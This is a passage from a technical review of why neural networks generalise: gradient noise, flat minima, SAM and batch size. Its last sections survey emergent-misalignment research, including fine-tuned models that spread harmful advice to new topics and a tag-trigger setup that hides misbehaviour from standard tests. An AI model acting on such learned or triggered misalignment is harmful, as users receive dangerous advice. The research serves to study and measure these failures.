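In the earlier example, the slopes were −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the full gradient was 2. If the blocks are (−1, 1) and (3, 5), their gradients are 0 and 4. The mean square of these gradients is 8, of which 4 is the square of the full gradient and 4 is the variance between blocks. If the blocks are (−1, 5) and (1, 3), both gradients are 2 and the variance is zero.

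That variance is the strength of the gradient noise SGD would have if it used those blocks as mini-batches. The penalty therefore steers training towards places where the noise would be weak, as SGD does on average according to Smith, Dherin and colleagues, but without any random movement. If noise helps by knocking the parameters out of sharp minima at random, the full-batch runs should have done worse, and they didn't. Their performance fits the view that noise helps through its average effect on the direction of training, which the penalty reproduces. Geiping and colleagues had proposed this explanation themselves, describing gradient noise as an "intermediate factor".

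Other results from the same study support this conclusion. SGD that used its mini-batches in the same order every epoch still reached 95.25% accuracy, and Geiping and colleagues attributed most of the small drop in accuracy to batch normalisation. Splitting the data into mini-batches mattered much more than choosing them at random. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD changed its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, within the variation between runs, as one would expect if SGD already had the benefit the penalty provides.

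The penalty also accounted for only a small part of the recovery. Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 of the 20.3 points between plain full-batch training and SGD. The only substitute for noise in those runs was a larger step size. The last 1.8 points still cut the number of errors by about 30%. Doubling the learning rate helped only when the penalty was present, so those points depend on both the penalty and the higher rate.

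The experiment does not rule out a role for flatness. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction around each solution. The curve was steeper for plain full-batch training than for SGD, but clipping and the penalty flattened it until it resembled SGD's. Their method of computing the penalty is also closely related to SAM, because it compares each block's gradient at the current weights with its gradient slightly uphill. However, lowering the loss at one nearby point for the whole dataset was evidently not enough, since SAM applied to the full gradient averaged only 68.8% without clipping, with very large differences between runs.

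One counterexample is enough to show that image classifiers can generalise well without gradient noise. It does not show how much noise contributes to generalisation in an ordinary run. Geiping and colleagues also note that full-batch training may itself be chaotic enough for a statistical model to describe it.

### Training that sees each example once

All the experiments so far used many epochs, but large language models learn most of what they know in *single-pass training*, which uses each example only once. Every mini-batch is a fresh sample from the source, so the model has no fixed set of examples to memorise, and its loss on the next mini-batch is a fair estimate of its loss on unseen data. Gradient noise could still affect which solution the model reaches.

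Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They used three models:

- ResNet-18, on five million synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10
- ConvNext-T, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection
- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text

The multi-epoch runs repeated a small subset of each dataset. ImageNet was too small for a true single pass, so ten epochs of randomly altered images approximated one.

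After the same number of updates, larger batches gave a lower loss throughout single-pass training. In multi-epoch training, larger batches were also ahead at first, but levelled off at a higher loss than smaller ones. Vyas and colleagues concluded that noise improves the final solution only when training repeats data. In a single pass, the advantage of small batches is that each update takes less computation.

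The plateau in the multi-epoch result could reflect the larger batch repeating data after far fewer updates, as well as its weaker noise. Hoffer and colleagues raised the same difficulty. The text subset held about 100 million tokens in sequences of 2,048, so one pass through it takes about 95 updates at a batch size of 512 and about 760 at a batch size of 64.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether noise had led single-pass training to a different solution by raising the batch size partway through. For GPT-2-small, they raised it from 64 to 512 after 2,880 updates. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a model trained at 512 from the beginning. If the small-batch run had settled in a different region, the two curves should have stayed different. They call the shared route the "golden path" and describe SGD as a noisy version of it.

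They also measured the distance between models' predictions. For each test example, they added up the absolute differences between two models' probabilities and halved the total. If one model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.2. Soon after the switch, the model that had started with small batches was no further from a large-batch model than two large-batch models with different starting weights were from each other.

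The results from Vyas and colleagues are good evidence that noise has little lasting effect on performance in single-pass training. However, they compared predictions on data from the same source as the training data, where a broad and a narrow solution can agree, so the comparison could miss an effect on breadth. One epoch of fine-tuning on insecure code is single-pass training, so these results give less reason to expect noise to matter there, but they do not test it.

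Vyas and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss in single-pass training on the synthetic images. Even when every example is new, therefore, the result can depend on more than training speed. A preference for some solutions over others can help, although the preference created by small batches did not.

### Very small batches in language models

The results in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) seem at first to contradict this. They trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and four optimisers, and tuned the learning rate and averaging settings each time. Every optimiser reached its lowest loss at a batch size of 1.

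The results differ because Vyas and colleagues compared runs after the same number of updates, while Marek and colleagues compared them after the same number of tokens. With sequences of 512 tokens, 600 million tokens are enough for about 1.2 million updates at a batch size of 1, but only 286 at 4,096. When Vyas and colleagues plotted their image results against the number of examples, larger batches did worse in their study too. Both studies therefore fit the view that small batches make better use of data and computation but don't lead to a special kind of solution.

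Earlier studies had found that very small batches performed poorly in language models. Marek and colleagues traced much of this to β₂, the setting that controls how quickly Adam forgets old squared gradients. At β₂ = 0.95, a squared gradient loses half its weight in about 13.5 updates. That covers roughly 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512, but only 13 or 14 at a batch size of 1, so the average becomes very erratic. To keep the half-life fixed in tokens, they used this rule:

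new β₂ = old β₂^(new batch size/old batch size)

Reducing the batch size from 512 to 1 changes β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. When Marek and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with β₂ adjusted this way, batch sizes of 16 and 32, which had done worse before, performed as well as 128 and 256. Raising the batch size from 1 to 1,024 made the best learning rate about 3 times as high, much less than the 32 times that the square-root rule predicts.

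The advantage of small batches largely held up in bigger models. With 124 million parameters, Adam at a batch size of 1 matched AdamW at 512 after both learning rates were tuned. With 1.3 billion parameters and a batch size of 1, Adam did better than AdamW at 512, and plain SGD matched AdamW. But tuning AdamW at that size would have taken too much compute, so it ran with published settings and might have done better if tuned.

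They also fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics problems for five epochs. With Adam, they could reduce the batch size from 16 to 1 when they raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.997. Changing the batch size in a fine-tuning experiment without adjusting β₂ therefore changes two things at once, so a difference in behaviour between runs may not come from gradient noise.

Dang and colleagues' 2026 experiments with larger batches also concern how efficiently training lowers the loss. None of these language-model experiments shows that small batches work better because they lead to flatter minima.

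### Drawing networks at random

If flat minima take up more of parameter space than sharp ones, training might find them without gradient noise. The related *volume hypothesis* is that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. Researchers test it with *Guess and Check*, which draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it fits the training data, and otherwise tries again. The method uses no gradients, so neither gradient noise nor step size can affect the result.

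A simple bound shows why it might work. Suppose a random network has probability p of computing exactly the right function. Such a network always survives the check, while one that is wrong on a fraction e of cases survives n training examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. On average, the share of surviving networks with an error rate of e or more is at most (1 − e)ⁿ/p. If p is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and e is 10%, about 700 examples lower this limit to 1%, however many parameters the networks have. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) develops a bound of this kind, in which the number of examples needed depends on −log p. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) derives an upper bound of 22 examples for each of three small student networks learning from a teacher network.

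Whether p is large enough depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that standard networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions, which tend to generalise when they fit the data. Guess and Check no longer found good solutions with an architecture designed to lack this preference for simple functions. If the paper is right, generalisation comes more from how weights translate into functions than from the shape of the loss around a minimum.

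Drawing random networks until one fits the training data is practical only for tiny problems. A random function matches 32 yes-or-no labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), compared random draws with SGD at a batch size of 2, keeping only networks that made no training errors. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in the earlier experiments and found that random draws did worse than SGD, especially in wide networks.

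Alexander and colleagues then proved that either answer can hold. They studied networks that recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements by multiplying several weight matrices. As the network gets wider, Guess and Check gets worse until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In a two-layer linear network, for example, each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms. With enough width, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting some gives no information about the rest.

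Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with suitably normalised weights, Guess and Check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. A product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant direction, so randomly drawn deep networks are already close to low rank.

In these experiments, gradient descent from small random weights generalised well in both wide and deep networks, even though it used all the data in every step and so had no gradient noise. In the wide networks, neither noise nor volume can explain this success, which leaves the starting point and the path taken during training. Both matter even more in fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model instead of random weights. The volume of broad and narrow solutions within reach of that model is more relevant than their volume in the whole parameter space.

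## Whether flatness predicts performance on unseen data

Gradient noise, large steps and sheer volume can each lead training to a flat minimum. Whether a flat minimum does better on unseen data is a separate question, and researchers have made three different claims about it:

- Among trained networks, the flatter ones tend to do better (correlation).
- A network does better because it is flat (cause).
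- Training methods designed to find flat minima produce better networks (intervention).

Flatness and performance on unseen data can be correlated because some training setting, such as batch size, changes both. A method designed to find flat minima can also improve performance for a reason unrelated to flatness. The claim that flatness itself improves performance therefore needs separate evidence.

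### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large test of the correlation between flatness and performance on unseen data. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They varied seven settings, including batch size, learning rate, depth and width, and stopped each run when its training loss reached a fixed threshold. They then calculated 40 measures that might predict the generalisation gap, including several measures of sharpness.

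To score a measure, they took every pair of networks and checked whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. The score, called Kendall's rank correlation, is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. A score of 0.5 means 75% of pairs agree.

A measure can get a high score by tracking just one setting. One that recorded only a network's depth, and guessed at random between networks of equal depth, would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth measure then scored only 0.11. Sharpness-based measures did best overall, including the one Keskar and colleagues had used and others derived from PAC-Bayes bounds. Many measures based on the size of the weights tended to rank networks in the wrong order.

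Even with this control, two networks that differ only in batch size may differ in flatness and in performance for separate reasons. Jiang and colleagues called their method a "small step" towards identifying causes.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. If a measure ranks networks correctly in 95 groups of experiments and gets every pair wrong in the other 5, its average error is 5%, but its error in the worst group is 100%. They argued that a satisfactory theory must work across the whole range of settings studied, so they scored each measure by its worst group. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of runs, drawn from thousands of runs on the same two image collections. By this score, no measure did better than a coin flip, and every measure failed completely in at least one group.

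This standard is strict, because a measure fails if it does badly in a single group. The results for individual settings are more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training data. None reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures did so in a large share of the groups. When the learning rate changed, measures based on weight size did better than the others, including sharpness. This is a problem for the argument from gradient noise, because the learning rate is one of the two settings that determine the noise temperature.

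Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case in which a quantity predicts performance without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes of points with a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. It picks the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Small weights indicate a wide gap between the classes, which limits the error on new points. But doubling the weights after training doesn't move any point across the line, so the error stays the same. Both the small weights and the low error come from data that are easy to separate. Flatness could likewise predict performance without causing it.

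### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the correlation on larger, newer networks, most of them transformers. They focused on worst-case adaptive sharpness and compared only models with the same architecture and training data. In the table, a positive correlation means that sharper models made more errors, as the flatness claim predicts.

| Models | Number | Relation between sharpness and test error |
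|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Strongly positive within groups trained in the same way, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Not strongly positive even within groups, and −0.68 in one version |
| Vision transformers, trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet | 72 | Did not identify the best models |
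| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on shifted data | 72 | Consistently negative |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | 0.04 at most |

The correlation held only among ResNets trained with the same image alterations. Sharpness did not predict test error among the vision transformers trained on ImageNet, even though their errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.

The correlation reversed for CLIP, an image model that had first learned from a much larger dataset. Flatter models did worse on all three kinds of shifted test data, which were artistic renderings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the reversal to the learning rate. In their experiments, a higher rate generally gave a flatter model. When a network starts from random weights, a higher rate can also improve accuracy, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a higher rate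 still gave a flatter model, but it also changed more of what the model already knew, including the knowledge that helped it with sketches.

The BERT models are the closest parallel to broad and narrow solutions. They all learned from the same examples with the same settings, and differed only in the classifier's random starting values and the order of the data. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the usual kind, but differed greatly on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not imply "the actor paid the doctor", though the words are the same. Accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. The models had evidently learned different rules, but sharpness did not distinguish them.

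Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. They illustrate this with a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients 1 and 0 has a sharpness of 1 on both measures, while one with coefficients 0.6 and 0.6 has an average-case sharpness of 1.2 and a worst-case sharpness of 0.6. The first solution is therefore flatter on the average-case measure, and the second is flatter on the worst-case measure. Solutions like the first tend to be right when only a few inputs matter, and solutions like the second tend to be right when all inputs matter about equally. Even in a task where the researchers knew which measure to use, its rank correlation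 with test loss was only about 0.8.

### Language models with the same loss

One earlier result does link flatness to performance beyond the original training task. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained language models on simplified datasets where they could tell when the loss had reached its lowest possible value. They produced models with that loss by training for longer after it had levelled off, making the model larger, or changing the training algorithm. Among these models, the flatter ones transferred better to other tasks.

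They also proved that ordinary mini-batch noise biases the training of language models towards flatter minima, and that in a synthetic language, the flattest of the models with minimal loss transfers to other tasks. The first proof fits the earlier point that low gradient fluctuation and low sharpness can coincide under cross-entropy.

A later paper, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, cites the result as evidence that flatness helps a model's internal representations transfer, but it also reports many networks that became sharper and also performed better. The results for CLIP and BERT also show that the pattern does not hold for fine-tuned models in general.

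Transfer experiments measure how useful a pre-trained model's representations are for another task, whereas breadth concerns what a fine-tuned model does on unfamiliar prompts without further training. The BERT experiment is closer to a test of breadth, and it showed no relation with flatness. But it used worst-case adaptive sharpness, so it does not rule out a relation with some other measure of flatness.

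### When the flattest solution does not generalise

If flatness caused good performance, the flattest solution should perform well. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested this with a task simple enough to prove results about. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two numbers. In their experiments, each list had 30 numbers and the networks learned from 100 examples.

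One study trained small two-layer networks using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) with one example per mini-batch, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. In theory, this method favours solutions that fit the training data exactly and have a low trace. Whether the solution it found performed well on unseen data depended on small details of the architecture.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
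|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A *bias* is a constant added to a neuron's input, and it allows a network to memorise. The possible inputs are the corners of a 30-dimensional cube, and a flat cut can separate any one corner from the rest. A neuron with a bias can therefore be active for one training example and output zero for every other input. With 100 of these neurons, the network gives the correct answer on all 100 training examples and outputs zero everywhere else, so it is wrong on all but 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs.

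This network is nevertheless as flat as any exact fit can be. With squared loss, the Hessian trace at an exact fit is twice the average squared gradient of the output over the training examples. Suppose one neuron is active on an example, with activation a and outgoing weight v. Then:

squared gradient = 31 × v² + a²

The 31 comes from the 30 inputs, each of which is 1 when squared, plus the bias. A correct answer requires v × a to be 1 or −1, so this sum cannot fall below 2√31, or about 11.1. The trace therefore cannot fall below about 22.3, and the same limit applies when several neurons are active. The memorising network reaches this limit. A network with four active neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs, also reaches it and is correct on every input, so the trace does not distinguish the two networks.

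The adaptive trace can distinguish the four-neuron network from a memorising network that fails on every unseen input. In the simplest version of the construction, it is 8 for the four-neuron network and at least 409 for the memorising one, because cutting off a single corner takes large weights. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim for the ordinary trace, but not for every measure of flatness.

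Without biases, a neuron is active on about half of all inputs, so it can't single out one example. Wen and colleagues prove that every flattest solution then generalises, if the number of examples is roughly proportional to the length of the input. With simplified batch normalisation, the flat solution was also easy to interpret. The first-layer weights attached to each of the two relevant inputs had a combined size of about 42, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

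With biases, SAM reached a flatter minimum than full-batch training with weight decay but did much worse on new inputs, so lowering sharpness can worsen generalisation. With simplified layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly even though a memorising solution was just as flat, so something other than the trace must have led it to the better solution.

### Sharper networks that do better

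In the *Function-Centric Perspective* experiments, researchers trained the same image classifier several times for each of ten random seeds. Within each seed, they kept the starting weights and data order the same and changed only the *regularisation*, meaning methods that discourage overfitting. The methods were weight decay, SAM, and random rotation and cropping of the images. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For both sharpness measures, including relative flatness, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

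| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Altered images | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest network was the least accurate and the sharpest was the most accurate. The pattern was similar for other architectures and for CIFAR-100, with some exceptions on TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs. There, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering the Fisher–Rao norm.

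The researchers suggest that sharpness reflects how complex or tightly constrained a function the network has learned. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and varied the gap between the rings. Every network classified all the new points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap shrank. A sharp minimum can therefore result from a narrow boundary between classes as well as from memorisation.

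Some of these results may have a simpler explanation. Cross-entropy makes a confident model look flat, and networks trained without regularisation tend to be overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 18.6 percentage points for the network with no regularisation, compared with 1.4 for the one trained with altered images and SAM. Chen and colleagues note that weight decay keeps the weights small, which can make a network sharper under cross-entropy even as it generalises better. Much of the measured rise in sharpness may therefore reflect lower confidence, which closer rings probably also cause.

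Either way, the measures are poor guides to performance. In another experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels, which it memorised. Its relative flatness was 47, making it about 100 times flatter by that measure than the most accurate network in the table. By the Fisher–Rao norm, which was 283 for the random-label network, it was the sharper of the two. But the researchers calculated both values using the correct labels, which the network had not learned, so neither describes the minimum it had reached.

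### Flatness as insensitivity to small changes

Chen and colleagues propose that sharpness measures how strongly a network responds to small changes in its input. The first layer of a network multiplies inputs by weights. If a network has a single input x and a first-layer weight w, raising x by 1% has exactly the same effect as raising w by 1%. In terms of slopes:

slope with respect to x = (w/x) × slope with respect to w

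At a flat minimum, the output changes little when the weights move. As long as the weight w is not large compared with the input x, the output must also change little when the input moves, which Chen and colleagues call *compression*. For networks with many inputs, they prove that the average sensitivity to the input is at most a constant times the square root of the Hessian trace, where the constant depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs.

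In experiments with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered both sharpness and sensitivity. Among 181 trained vision transformers, those with lower adaptive sharpness were generally less sensitive, though two families of models did not fit the pattern. The relation disappeared without a correction for the sizes of the weights and inputs.

Compression helps when new data differ from the training data by something like noise, such as a typing error, but it can hurt when a small difference matters, such as a one-word change to a question about a long document. This could explain why flatness is linked to better performance in some experiments and worse performance in others.

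It also suggests how flatness might lead to breadth, since a model that responds similarly to similar prompts should carry a learned behaviour from one to the next. But the proof covers only very small changes to the input. Requests for Python code and for medical advice are very different, and a model can be insensitive to small changes in each while treating the two quite differently.

### Data from several sources

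Some models must learn from several sources and then work on a new one, such as photographs from a different camera. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, calculate how much loss to expect there beyond the lowest possible average. With one parameter, their formula is approximately:

expected extra loss = s²/(2Kh) + σ²h/2

Here K is the number of training sources, h is the average curvature, and s² is the variance of the slopes across sources at the best overall setting of w. The formula also assumes that random noise with standard deviation σ shifts the parameter after training. If K is 4, s² is 1 and σ is 0.1, the extra loss is 0.13 when h is 1, 0.05 when h is 5, and 0.50 when h is 100, so the best minimum has an intermediate curvature.

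Curvature helps in the first term because steep walls limit how far disagreement between sources can move the minimum, as in the tilted valley described earlier. It hurts in the second term only because of the added noise, without which the formula would always favour a sharper minimum. The theorem also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, and this condition fails in large networks with whole surfaces of exact fits. The theorem therefore gives a reason to doubt that flatness alone is enough for new kinds of data, but it can't be used to calculate the best curvature for a language model.

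### How SAM works and how much it helps

SAM is the most direct test of the claim that aiming for flatness improves performance. In symbols, its uphill step and its update are:

w′ = w + ρ × gradient at w / length of that gradient

new w = w − η × gradient at w′

Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another, both parameters are 0.1 away from the minimum, and SAM's uphill move has length ρ = 0.05. The ordinary gradient is 0.1 in the gentle direction and 10 in the steep one. The uphill move is almost entirely in the steep direction, so the gradient there rises to 15, while in the gentle direction it stays at about 0.1. SAM therefore increases the step in steep directions. The uphill distance is fixed, so this happens even very close to the minimum, and the parameters keep bouncing across a steep valley instead of settling. Each SAM update needs two gradient calculations instead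 of one.

In the *Function-Centric Perspective* experiments, SAM raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.4 percentage points without other regularisation, but by only 2.2 points when the network also trained on altered images. The corresponding gains on CIFAR-100 were 2.6 and 0.8 points. The researchers were not trying to maximise accuracy, and their best CIFAR-10 network scored well below the 95.7% that Geiping and colleagues reached with ordinary SGD. SAM would therefore probably add less than 7.4 points in a well-tuned run.

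They also varied the radius ρ, without altered images:

| Radius ρ | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 72.0% | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 0.023 |
| 0.025 | 77.4% | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 14.8 |

Only the smallest radius gave a flatter network than ordinary training, and its gain was small. The best radius gave a much sharper network. By these measures, then, flatness does not explain why SAM improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that SAM makes a network robust in a few important directions near the solution without making it flat by broader measures. The result does not contradict the low traces Wen and colleagues found, because their study used squared loss, one example per mini-batch and a different measure of sharpness.

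### What SAM favours besides flatness

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, found that SAM also changes which features a network learns first. They studied a simple two-layer classifier that gives each input feature its own coefficient, the product of two weights. When it learns from a single example, ordinary gradient descent always increases the coefficient of the strongest feature fastest. Under SAM, the growth rate of the coefficient for a feature of strength μ is:

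growth rate = 2μ × (1 − ρμ/n)

Here n depends on the weights, and it is small early in training if the starting weights are small. The table gives the growth rates for two features when ρ is 1.

| Method and stage | Feature of strength 1 | Feature of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 4 |
| SAM early in training, n = 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| SAM later in training, n = 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

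SAM's uphill step temporarily shrinks the weights of strong features the most. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so the strong features then receive smaller updates. As the weights grow, a fixed uphill step has less effect and the strongest feature dominates. If the weights start too small, all the coefficients shrink to zero and the network learns nothing.

Moon and colleagues prove that if the loss falls to zero and the classifier converges to a fixed direction, SAM ends up favouring the same kind of solution as gradient descent. The preference for weak features is therefore temporary, and whether it affects the result depends on when training stops. It does not occur in networks with only one layer. They also trained a small image network on MNIST with each method and mapped which pixels influenced its answers. The network trained with gradient descent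 relied mainly on the strokes of the digits, while the one trained with SAM gave more weight to the background. This agrees with the theory, but it is a visual comparison on an easy task.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can end after a few dozen updates, when an early preference of this kind could still matter. If a model fine-tuned with SAM behaved more broadly than one fine-tuned with an ordinary optimiser, the cause could be the order in which it learned features rather than the flatness of the solution.

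## What breadth of behaviour is and how it is measured

To find out whether SAM, a small batch or a high learning rate makes a fine-tuned model behave more broadly, researchers need a measure of breadth. "Generalisation" is too loose a word for it, because people use it for at least three different outcomes:

- A model handles new examples from the same source as its training data.
- It carries a learned behaviour over to prompts unlike the training examples.
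- It loses a behaviour that earlier training gave it, and the loss shows on many topics.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. If the model then gives bad answers to new medical questions, it has generalised in the ordinary sense. If it also gives bad financial advice, the behaviour has spread to a new topic. If it praises a tyrant when a user asks whom to invite to dinner, the behaviour has spread further, since neither the topic nor the request resembles the training examples. But if it explains how to make a poison when asked, it may have learned nothing new, because the original model may already have known the answer and fine-tuning may only have stopped it from refusing.

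### New topics, new tasks and lost refusals

When a model trained on bad medical advice also gives bad financial advice, this is weaker evidence of breadth than it looks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a separate model on harmful examples from each of the 12 combinations, then tested every model on all 12. Harmful behaviour usually carried over more to a new topic than to a new task. A model taught bad medical advice should therefore give bad financial advice more readily than it writes a harmful summary of a medical article. Transfer between advice and tutoring was strong in both directions, possibly because both tell the user directly what to do.

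Researchers need a separate test for lost refusals, in which they send the model openly harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used StrongREJECT, a standard set of such requests, to test models trained on risky financial advice. They saw no strong sign of misalignment on this test, although the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Evans also describes the insecure-code model as quite different from a jailbroken model, which complies with harmful requests.

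*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* takes the opposite view, proposing that fine-tuning broke the controls that earlier training had placed on a text predictor, which then fell back on its default behaviour. The StrongREJECT result is evidence against a complete loss of those controls, which should make the model comply with harmful requests much more often. The controls may still have been partly lost, and some explanations of how this happens rely on the curvature of the loss surface.

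### Why test loss cannot reveal breadth

The test loss of the medical model is:

average over new medical examples of −ln(probability of the example's answer)

Every term in this average comes from a medical prompt. Two models that give the same probabilities on medical prompts therefore have the same test loss, even if one behaves normally in every other conversation and the other recommends violence.

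Such pairs can be made in practice, at least roughly. In *em-risky_financial-narrow*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cds-jb describes a broad and a narrow version of Qwen3-14B, an open language model. Both were trained on the same 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with the same settings, but the narrow version's loss had an extra term that penalised departures from the original model's word probabilities in ordinary conversations. Both versions gave misaligned answers to questions about finance, and the narrow version did so 23.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the original model. On eight general questions, the broad version gave misaligned answers 33.5% of the time and the narrow version never did.

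The zero applies only to questions like those in that test. Earlier narrow versions had still shown misalignment outside the narrow domain, because the ordinary conversations used for the penalty did not cover the questions where it appeared. The developer had to add 1,500 answers to questions about values and identity.

A model can also look narrow because the test leaves out the behaviour's trigger. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, added an instruction to every harmful training prompt, telling the model to put its answer between start and end tags. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions from models trained on bad medical advice with this instruction.

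| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

The behaviour had spread far beyond medicine, but a standard test would have detected almost none of it. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers in one model. The behaviour depended less on the instruction for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without it.

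These models saw no examples of good behaviour. In Betley and colleagues' earlier trigger experiment, such examples penalised misbehaviour when the trigger was absent. Here nothing in the data penalised a model that misbehaved everywhere, yet the models still misbehaved mostly when the trigger was present. The lack of such a penalty is therefore not enough to make a behaviour spread.

### Judges and thresholds

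Most studies use Betley and colleagues' scoring method, which counts a coherent answer as misaligned if a language model scores it below 30 for alignment. The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on which model is the judge. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* gave the same 400 answers, from one model trained on risky financial advice, to three judges. GPT-4o marked 9.85% as misaligned, the open model GPT-OSS 5.75%, and Llama-3.1-8B 0.50%. This was a small audit by one person, and it doesn't establish which judge was right.

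Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that the measured rate of misalignment can depend on whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned. For a model trained on bad legal advice, 26.87% of answers were misaligned if the limit was "below 30" and 42.00% if it was "30 or below", because the judge so often chose that round number. They recommend averaging over the probabilities the judge gives to each possible score. This method gave 32.71% under both rules, but it does not remove differences between judges.

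Language-model judges agree only moderately with human raters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared one judge's scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60. That is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of prompts, but poor for deciding whether a particular answer is misaligned.

These choices affect the measured size of an effect more than whether an effect is detected. Schreiber and Goldstein classified 23 training runs twice, once by the average alignment score and once by the share of low scores. The same seven runs showed emergent misalignment both times. But the two classifications used the same scores, so the comparison tests the choice of summary statistic and not the choice of judge.

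### Questions, filters and controls

The choice of questions can change the rate as much as the choice of judge. A critic commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the large effects in the original experiment came from hand-picked questions, or from questions whose format matched the training data. The post reports a stronger effect in small models trained on bad advice, which gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. But the newer models were trained on requests for advice, and many of the test questions are also requests for suggestions. One of the eight standard questions is about how to make a quick buck, which is within the training domain of a model trained on risky financial advice.

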